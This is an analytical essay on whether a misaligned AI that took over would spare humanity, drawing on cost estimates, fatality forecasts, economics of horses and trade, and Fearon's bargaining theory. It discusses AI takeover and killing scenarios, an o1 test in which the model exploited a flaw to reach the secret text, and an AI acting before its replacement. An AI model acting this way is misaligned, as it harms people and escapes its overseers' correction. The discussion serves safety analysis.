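Suppose that machines hold all the power in the solar system and have no rivals. They could use every planet and all of the Sun's light, so people would survive only if the machines chose to leave them something. Optimists often point out that the Earth would be a tiny part of the machines' resources. Whether this is a good reason for hope depends on how much the machines would give up by leaving us the Earth, and on whether they would have any motive to leave it to us.

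### Asking a billionaire for $77

Yudkowsky tried to refute this kind of optimism in 2024. A civilization with collectors all around the Sun would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it collected if it left a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compared this to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the head of LVMH, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is about $77. Arnault would never notice the loss, but a stranger who asked him for it would almost certainly get nothing.

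The loss may be larger. If collectors near Mercury turned edge-on to avoid shading the Earth, the swarm would lose 0.0014% of its power. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $2.3 million. One reader estimated that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so he does give away sums of that size, but to causes he has chosen.

Another reader argued that Arnault can't give $77 to everyone who asks, because giving it to the whole world would cost more than $600 billion, over three times what he has, whereas an AI would only have to spare one Earth. Someone replied that every earlier AI that had helped to create this one could ask for a planet too. But a thousand claims the size of Earth's would still take less than a millionth of the Sun's light.

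Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted people to live could easily keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He thinks this argument depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants people to live, and very little on the size of the solar system. He is right about an AI that cares nothing for people, because it would have no reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources for them. But the size of that share matters a great deal if the AI cares slightly.

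He also assumes that at least one AI would want all the light. He expects this because a company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would call that AI a failure and build another. As evidence of where training leads, he cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, launched a new copy of the server and made it print the secret text the model was looking for. The model persisted at a set task, but the task had a clear end, so the test is weak evidence about whether an AI would want a whole star.

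### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, considered an AI indifferent to people. Such an AI could take both sunlight and the energy in living things, as long as burning the forests yielded more energy than harvesting them took. Soares recalled, without rechecking, that a square metre of living things holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He was about right for land, where each square metre holds roughly 130 million joules in burnable matter and receives about 16 million joules of sunlight a day. The AI would therefore get a one-time gain equal to about eight days of sunlight.

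Soares also thinks people would be a threat because, having built one superintelligent AI, they might build another that could compete with it. Killing them could be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that watching them would take few resources. Suppose each of eight billion people had two artificial guards, and each guard needed 700 watts, as a computer with the brain's processing power might if it ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. Together the guards would draw about 11 TW, or one part in 34 trillion of the Sun's output. But that is also more than half of what humanity uses today, so powering the guards might be a heavy burden for machines that had only just taken over.

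The post is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and Soares makes weaker claims about other cases. He told his critics that he was not highly confident that people would be denied a small future on a spare asteroid.

### What a delay would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks machines that spared people would mainly lose time, because they would have to build more slowly to keep the climate livable. In his reply to Soares, he guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He put the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the machines' eventual resources.

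Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that leaving humanity the Earth would delay an AI's expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could otherwise reach. We can check these numbers against the rate at which the expansion of the universe puts stars out of reach.

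| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 billion | 8 cents |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 30 billion | $2.60 |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 360 billion | $31 |
| 3.3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 trillion | $100 |

A month may be too short. Sparing the Earth would mean building less industry on it before moving into space. If machines left with an industry K times smaller than they could have built, and their industry doubled in a time T, they would fall behind by

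T × log₂ K.

If an AI civilization stopped at a tenth of what Earth's land could power, people could survive its waste heat, and it would be 3.3 doublings short of using all of that power. If it doubled every year, that would delay it by 3.3 years. To keep the delay under a month, it would have to double every nine days. Even the longer delay would lose it less than a billionth of what it could reach, so the estimates of the loss are more secure than the estimates of the delay.

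This argument applies to machines that can coordinate. Among rivals, even a month's head start could decide who wins, and Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. If the rivals all agreed to wait equally long, the pause would again be a small sacrifice. But if one group owned most of the factories near farmland, it would bear most of the loss unless the others compensated it.

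### How much caring is enough?

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on many minor concerns, including honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's motives were as varied as ours, even a slight concern for the civilization that built it might be enough for it to leave humanity the Earth.

A simple model shows when this would work. Let an AI divide resources R between keeping people alive, which gets x, and everything else. Suppose that it cares about people with a small weight w, and that each doubling of what it spends on either purpose adds the same amount of value. It then maximizes

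w ln x + (1 − w) ln(R − x),

and the best choice is x = wR. An AI with a weight of one billionth would spend a billionth of its resources on people, enough to pay for a delay of more than five years. But if value is simply proportional to the resources spent, the AI does best by putting everything into whichever purpose gives more value per unit. People would get nothing, however rich the AI became.

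A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made the same point using an analogy to fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will fill the pantry with peaches rather than set aside 1% of it for apples, unless he also wants variety. Similarly, an AI might sincerely prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer 30 billion extra stars to either.

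Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however much that fraction could achieve. He conceded that an AI which valued only the final arrangement of matter would not be willing to do this. Such an AI would see people only as the ones who happened to be using the atoms first. But he thinks most humans care about more than final arrangements, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

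With this answer, the dispute is about how AI systems come to have motives. Christiano finds it hard to believe that an AI built and trained among humans would reliably have no concern for them, because the process that forms preferences is messy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that picking up concerns from one's surroundings may be a quirk of human tribal life. Neither side has an example of a mind powerful enough for its motives to settle the question.

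Greenblatt has become less optimistic. He first estimated a chance of about 85% that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from compensation by other civilizations. In later comments, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. That amount would be enough for a delay of about six months.

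Even an AI willing to give up resources for humanity's sake might want something else from the Earth. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people who want to protect nature would still like to change parts of it, such as the wasps whose larvae eat living prey. An AI that liked humans might similarly remove their capacity for loneliness or music, or it might keep them as they are but govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. Greenblatt replies to the problem of competing uses by arguing that an AI could destroy the Earth for some other purpose and still keep people alive elsewhere with few extra resources. This addresses the competition for matter, but not the danger that the AI would want to alter the people.

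He also lists ways a small motive could fail in practice. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a serious loss, even though the delay would barely affect how many stars it could eventually reach. Or it might never get round to helping. Large human organizations rarely do well at small tasks unrelated to their main business, and saving humanity could be such a task for an AI focused on galaxies.

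### Pandas, frogs and temples

People have given up some of their own resources to spare weaker creatures. Deutz and colleagues estimated in *Financing Nature* (2020) that the world spent $124 to $143 billion on protecting wildlife and its habitats in 2019. That was about 0.15% of the world's income, more than a million times the share that Greenblatt thinks machines would give up by leaving humanity the Earth. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* (2026) puts the area in natural preserves at 18.43% of the globe, against an international goal of 30% by 2030.

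Deutz and colleagues estimate that the same governments spent $274 to $542 billion in 2019 on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm wildlife. Livestock now outweigh wild mammals more than ten to one. Concern for nature has also been uneven. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the panda, which people find charming, with the gastric-brooding frog, an Australian species that hatched its young in its stomach and died out in the 1980s. Some people did care about the frog, but too late to save it. Australian scientists later tried to clone it from frozen tissue.

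These wildlife losses happened when people took land that was valuable to them. Farming occupies more than a third of the world's land, and leaving much more of it wild would have been a large sacrifice. Machines that owned the Sun's whole output would give up far less by sparing the Earth. Human treatment of wildlife is therefore a better guide to the early years of a machine economy than to later ones, because farmland would still be a large share of what the machines could use in those early years.

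Powerful people also choose what to save, as they did when Egypt built the Aswan High Dam. In the 1960s, about 50 countries helped pay the roughly $40 million cost of cutting the temples of Abu Simbel into blocks and rebuilding them above the new reservoir. The temples survived because distant governments valued them, but Egypt still built the dam, and the reservoir forced around 100,000 Nubians to leave their homes.

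### Half of humanity, or nearly all of it?

Greenblatt originally estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Greenblatt thought industrial expansion had a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone. He later raised the chance that it would kill most people to about 35%.

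The rest of his estimate has little to do with resources. An AI might kill people to make its takeover easier or to stop them resisting afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that this would kill about a quarter of people on average, assuming industry did not kill everyone. He put the chance of extinction by an AI that actively wanted people dead or changed beyond recognition at 4%. A faint wish to keep people alive would not help much in either situation, because the AI would gain more from killing them than a few weeks' growth.

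John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, agrees with parts of this analysis but doubts that about half of humanity would die. He expects either few deaths or extinction. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, so they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids also limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. He compares this to airliner crashes. Roughly half of the crashes that kill anyone kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

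Levin estimates a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny group kept as if in a zoo. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

Greenblatt's 50% is an average, so it does not require half of humanity to die in any particular future. Disasters can also kill a large share of people without killing everyone. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans. But Levin is right that a fight to the death tends not to stop halfway. His argument applies mostly to the takeover itself. Machines that already held all power could disarm people without killing them, though they would need some reason to make the effort.

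He also raises an objection that applies to every calculation of this kind. When today's AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into something like delusion or malice, and have rarely weighed what they would gain and lose. If the same were true of more powerful systems, knowing that they would lose little by leaving us the Earth would not help us much to predict what they would do.

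Yudkowsky and Soares still think extinction is by far the most likely result. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare their book's title to warning a friend, who is about to drink poison, that he will die. A miracle cure might save him, but they see no reason to expect one.

### A smaller refuge

An AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight wish to preserve humans could boil the oceans if it first moved people into a shelter. He thinks sheltering people would take fewer resources than leaving them the Earth, and that scanning their brains and running them as software would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources.

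The power needed for a shelter depends mainly on food. If crops turned 2% of lamplight into food energy, and lamps turned half their electricity into light, a person who eats 100 watts' worth of food would need

100 W ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 10,000 W.

We can estimate the building materials from a 1975 NASA design for a rotating space habitat, which would house 10,000 people and weigh about 10 million tonnes, most of it radiation shielding. Enough copies for eight billion people would weigh 8 trillion tonnes, slightly more than the asteroid Eros, so Soares's spare asteroid would be nearly big enough. The table's last row is for computers at the Landauer limit, which could run eight billion artificial brains on about 23 MW.

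| What the machines leave for eight billion people | Power | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth with its sunlight | 174,000 TW | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes |
| Space habitats with crops under lamps | 80 TW | 8 × 10¹² tonnes |
| Digital copies of their minds | 0.00002 TW | very little |

Giving up the Earth's matter could be a bigger sacrifice for an AI civilization than giving up its sunlight. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. Jupiter and the Sun contain far more metal, but it is much harder to extract. An AI that wanted metal might therefore be reluctant to leave the Earth whole, even if it was willing to spare an asteroid.

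People in a habitat would lose the oceans, the forests and most other species. They would depend on the machines for air, and the machines would decide how many children they could have, because a habitat built for eight billion people could not support nine billion. People could hardly refuse to move if staying meant living on a dying planet.

A digital copy also raises the question of whether the person has survived. Greenblatt counts scanning someone without consent as death unless that person would accept it after reflection, though one reader thought many people might come to prefer it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the first person to master the simulated world could become its permanent dictator. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they suggest an AI might keep only a record of people's brains and perhaps sell it to aliens, who could run the copies for their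 own purposes.

Machines might also decide to protect the Earth from people. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* discusses a scenario in which a robot economy moves most of its activity into space to spare the Earth's environment, and whether people would live inside the resulting reserves or be kept out. After the United States made Yellowstone a national park in 1872, it forced out the Native Americans who lived there. An AI that valued whales and forests more than people could leave the Earth's sunlight unblocked and still move humanity somewhere smaller.

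## Working horses and human labour: trade, bargaining and force

If machines would not spare people out of goodwill, people might still earn a living by working for them. People might also keep their land and wealth if seizing them would take more resources than they are worth. People often cite the history of working horses as a warning against relying on work alone.

### Horses and tractors

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces how tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms. The number of these animals peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Feeding the country's horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed land, an area about the size of Germany, to grow food and fibre for people. They also turned over to cattle most of the roughly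 80 million acres that had been horse pasture.

Demand for the work that horses did was growing all this time. Total pulling power on American farms more than quadrupled between 1910 and 1960, but by then tractors supplied 97% of it.

After inflation, the price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed also became cheaper, because tractors helped farmers grow more of everything. These lower prices kept horses in use for decades alongside the machines that were replacing them. In 1940, nearly one farm in five had both.

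But cheaper labour could not save the horses in the long run, because they still had to eat. A mature horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Suppose those acres could instead grow $60 worth of wheat a year, and a tractor could do the horse's work for $50 a year. The horse's work would then be worth at most $50, so its owner would lose at least $10 a year by keeping it, even if the horse itself had been free. The $60 is the horse's subsistence cost, which is what the resources that keep it alive would yield in other uses.

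Breeders responded quickly to changes in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of rearing one. Olmstead and Rhode found that when this ratio fell permanently by 10%, the share of foals among the animals fell by about 7 to 9%. By around 1930, breeders were producing only half the foals needed to keep numbers steady.

Most of the decline came from this fall in breeding. Federally inspected plants killed about 3.4 million horses and mules from 1940 to 1958, mostly for dog and cat food, according to yearly figures in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Slaughter accounted for 30% of the fall in numbers over that period, although its share rose from 6% in 1940 to nearly half by 1956.

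### Where the comparison fails

Horses owned nothing and couldn't bargain over their feed, vote or organize an army. Their owners decided how many were born. The Horse Association of America campaigned against tractors, but it represented people in the horse trade.

Tractors also replaced farm workers, who fared very differently from the horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved at least 3.4 billion hours of farm work a year, equal to the work of about 1.7 million people. Farm workers could look for jobs in towns, and those who owned land could sell it or rent it out. Farmers could also vote, and when crop prices fell between the wars, partly because of tractors, they pressed the government for help.

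Workers who left the farms needed other jobs. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sets out three views of how AI will affect work: it could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. He thinks all three could happen at once. A machine civilization would be a harder case than the one in that debate, because by definition it could maintain and extend itself without human labour, so people would have jobs in it only if someone chose to hire them.

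### Comparative advantage and subsistence cost

In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a machine and a person who can each make circuit boards or cook meals, so economists have reason to expect that someone would still trade for human labour.

| | Circuit boards per hour | Meals per hour |
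|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine gives up five boards for every meal it cooks, and the person gives up only half a board. Suppose they trade at two boards per meal. In an hour the person cooks two meals and sells them for four boards, instead of making one board. The machine would have given up ten boards to cook those meals itself, so it gains six. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in cooking, although the machine cooks ten times as fast.

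The theory guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee the person a living. The machine will never pay more than five boards for a meal, so someone who cooks 20 meals a day can earn at most 100 boards. If the land and energy that keep this person alive could produce 150 boards a day, whoever controlled them would do better to make boards. People can live by their work alone only if

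qc ≥ s,

where q is the amount a person produces in a day, c is what it would cost the machines to produce each unit themselves, and s is the person's subsistence cost for that day. Better machines lower c, and they may raise s by finding more profitable uses for land.

The gap could become large. By a rough calculation, solar panels on each person's share of the world's farmland, about 6,000 square metres, could power about 85 of the 700-watt computers that might match a human brain. People can live on much less land. Bangladesh has about 770 square metres of land per person and grows nearly all its own rice, but solar panels on that area could still power 11 such computers. This comparison leaves out robot bodies and the energy needed to build the machines, and nobody yet has software that can do everything a person does.

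Yudkowsky argues that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour goes on existing, so it does not guarantee the survival of a horse whose work is worth less than its hay. He adds that Europeans could sometimes gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. The theory also assumes that neither side can simply take the other's goods.

Defenders of trade can reply that taking things by force also has serious drawbacks. French and British merchants bought furs from Native Americans for about two centuries because the hunters knew the country and fighting them would have ruined the business. Settlers who wanted farms needed the hunters' skills much less and their land much more. Machines would have a similar choice between trade and force for as long as they had a use for farmland.

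### Would people have anything to sell?

Landry overstates the case in claiming that humans would have nothing to offer machines that could do all physical and mental work themselves. The person in the example had something to sell even though the machine was better at both jobs. People also own land and mines, and they could offer not to resist.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, suggests that energy needs could determine whether people or machines do the jobs that don't require great strength or intelligence. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines use scarcer materials that take much energy to recover once they are scattered. People might therefore be cheaper to employ. A person also needs only about 100 watts of food, while the computer used for comparison needs 700 watts. But crops capture sunlight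 far less efficiently than solar panels. The computer would need 70 square metres of solar farm, less than a tenth of the land that supports one person in Bangladesh. Human labour saves energy only if the sunlight that falls on the crops has no other use.

Even if people kept their jobs, Pueyo expects wages would fall to the minimum needed to survive and work. He doesn't think owning companies would protect people either. In his model, a company grows by keeping what remains after it has paid wages, taxes, its owners and the cost of worn-out equipment, so companies that paid nothing to human owners would grow faster and eventually displace the rest. He calls the owners' role "parasitic" because they would live off systems more capable than themselves.

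This is a thought experiment in which governments do almost nothing to restrain markets and technology has almost no limits. In practice, governments could tax the machines and give everyone a share. The argument is also weaker for land than for companies. As a machine economy grew, it would have to pay landowners higher rents, if courts enforced their ownership. Someone with 6,000 square metres could live on 770 and rent out the rest. But many people own no land and would have to pay the higher rents, as tenants did in Abilene.

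Bostrom has suggested that even a tiny share of an enormous economy would be a fortune. Pueyo answers that such a share might not buy much food, because food prices could rise along with the economy if most of the growth were in online services while land stayed scarce. This objection is strongest while machines and people are competing for the same land. It would be weaker if machines could grow food cheaply in space or moved most of their industry there.

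### Why two sides fight when both would lose by it

Landry's defenders can still say that ownership is worthless if the machines can ignore it. Whether the machines would ignore it depends on how much they would lose in a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all, since war destroys things both sides value and both could do better by agreeing on the result in advance.

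He gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Each could fight at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them at least $31. More generally, suppose that machines would win a war with probability p and that fighting would cost them a fraction m of what is at stake. They would accept any agreement that gave them more than p − m, so humans could get at most

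1 − p + m.

If the machines had a 95% chance of winning and war would cost them 10%, humans could bargain for almost 15%. If the machines were 99.9% sure of winning and would lose only 0.1%, humans could bargain for at most 0.2%. In each case, both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but it may be a very poor one for humans.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks that humans and AI systems with different goals would probably find such a bargain. Mechanize makes training environments for AI and would gain from faster automation. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics offer no standard argument to answer. Fearon's theory at least gives the two sides a common way to test Barnett's claim, because it identifies what can stop rational parties from reaching an agreement.

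One obstacle is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. If both sides in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Fearon cites the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army, possibly because the Japanese had kept its strength secret.

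Barnett's side can answer that a powerful AI could demonstrate its abilities. This would work for some of them, such as designing a better engine. But if an AI revealed a flaw in a power grid's defences, engineers could fix it, and nobody could safely demonstrate a deadly virus. Humans might also hide their own plans, such as a way to cut power to the data centres. An AI that underestimated those plans might attack when negotiating would have served it better.

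Goods that can't be divided are another possible obstacle. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually compensate each other or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems, because the parties could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots but may not trust the loser to accept the result.

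Humans and machines could divide land, metal and sunlight fairly easily, but it is harder to compromise over survival. If people need ten square kilometres to feed themselves and the machines offer them one, most people will starve whether or not they accept. They would have little to lose by fighting, even with a very small chance of winning. It may also be hard to arrange a climate that suits both sides, though the machines could agree to limit their waste heat in exchange for something else.

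### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Rapid growth makes commitment the hardest problem, because an agreement that suits both sides today may not suit the stronger side next year. Suppose that humans and machines share $100 a year for 20 years, and that a war would cost each side $500. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year on the machines would have a 90% chance of winning.

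If humans fight now, they can expect 90% of $2,000, less the $500, which is $1,300. If they keep the peace, the machines can offer them at most the whole $100 this year. Next year humans would be too weak to gain anything by fighting, so the machines could demand everything. Peace is therefore worth at most $100 to humans. An agreement to give humans $70 every year would be worth $1,400 to them, and the machines would also prefer it to war. But humans know that the machines would gain by breaking it in the second year, so they do better to attack at once.

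Fearon stresses that the declining side may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders saw Russia's army growing. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength to press its claims in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

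Power usually shifts between countries over decades. A machine economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, so promises from the machines would be much harder to trust. An individual AI system might instead be the side losing power. If it expected its developers to replace it with a newer model next year, it would have a reason to act while it still could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the theory to countries and finds that commitment problems add most to the risk of war, since one government may attack a rival before AI makes that rival too strong.

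The history of New Zealand shows how population growth can undermine an agreement. In 1840, when the country had about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 settlers, Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. The treaty's Māori text guaranteed them full authority over their lands. By the end of the 1850s the settlers were in the majority. War followed in the 1860s, and the colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land. More than a century later, the treaty did become the legal basis for apologies and compensation, though the compensation covered only a small part of what Māori had lost.

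A growing power can sometimes make its promises more believable by giving up part of its strength. Fearon points out that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so the rivals had less reason to attack. Machines could leave humans in control of the chip factories, or let them keep a device that could destroy valuable equipment if the machines broke the agreement. Such a safeguard would have to keep working as the machines became more capable. If humans instead handed over power stations and computer chips to keep the peace, they would be giving the machines the means to demand more.

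### Contracts and property for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose building trust gradually by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make humans safer, whether or not the systems are conscious or deserve rights.

At present, an AI with goals of its own has nothing to gain from respecting human interests, because its owners can change its goals or switch it off, and it can't keep anything it earns. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. A single treaty would not solve the problem, because either side could break it. Small, repeated trades give both sides something to lose. If an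 AI can earn $10 from a person every week for years, cheating that person out of $50 would lose it more in future income than it gained. Each completed contract also makes it easier for the two sides to trust each other in the next one.

Repeated trade can prevent small betrayals, but it protects much less against an attack that would leave the other side permanently powerless. In one of Fearon's examples, two gunfighters would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of many more meetings does not help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein's best answer is that such an attack would also end the trade, so an attacker has more to lose when the trade is richer, but this holds only as long as machines need something from people.

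Property rights might outlast that need if many AI systems used them for protection from one another. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that people should care more about sharing laws with future machines than sharing values. Retired people produce little, yet workers don't usually seize their savings, partly because doing so would threaten everyone else's property. If machines relied on the same courts and land registers as humans, they might leave human property alone for the same reason.

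In New Zealand, settlers' land titles remained secure after the government took land from Māori. A society can protect its powerful members' property and still rob everyone else, especially if the two groups are easy to tell apart. Hanson's argument would be stronger if humans and machines owned property jointly, because then a machine could not take the human share of a company without harming other machines' investments.

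Some conflicts could arise even if property were secure. AI systems that could own land might legally outbid people for farmland. People who sold would have the money, but their neighbours might no longer be able to afford food. Governments could tax the machines or forbid the sale of some land, if they were strong enough to enforce the rules.

### What a settlement would leave people

Assuming that AI transforms the economy this century, Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%. He thinks humans will very likely trade at some point with AI systems that do not share their exact values. He has also suggested that people could live well on a very small share of a much larger economy.

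One critic accepts that negotiation is likely but objects to the probable terms. A superior AI would have no selfish reason to give humans more than it would lose by fighting them, which is the limit in Fearon's model. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of the world's land. They could secure that much by threats alone only if the machines expected to lose at least 4% of everything at stake in a war, through damage or the risk of defeat. The critic doubts that people could do so much harm to a powerful AI that had spread across the world, even with every nuclear weapon on Earth.

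The size of the economy also matters. Humanity's present energy use of 20 TW would be 0.01% of a total of 200,000 TW, which is more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A share that small could support humanity comfortably once machines had large collectors in space, but it would be far too little while most of the economy was still on the ground.

Barnett's best reply is that this period could be short. Each time the machine economy doubled, the share of it that humans needed would halve, so an agreement that seemed to require a lot of the machines' resources at first would soon require only a small fraction of them. Humans would also have the most bargaining power at the beginning, when the machines still depended on human factories and permission. Humans could use that power to obtain ownership of land and a fixed share of future output before their position weakened.

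The critic answers that the machines' losses from a war could shrink just as quickly, or faster. If humans needed 4% of the land and could threaten to destroy only 1% of what the machines valued, the agreement might provide for a quarter of the population. Both the machines and the people it included might prefer that to war. Humanity as a whole would still be much worse off than it is now, and the critic sees no reason to hurry towards this outcome by building AI systems before anyone knows how to give them compatible goals.
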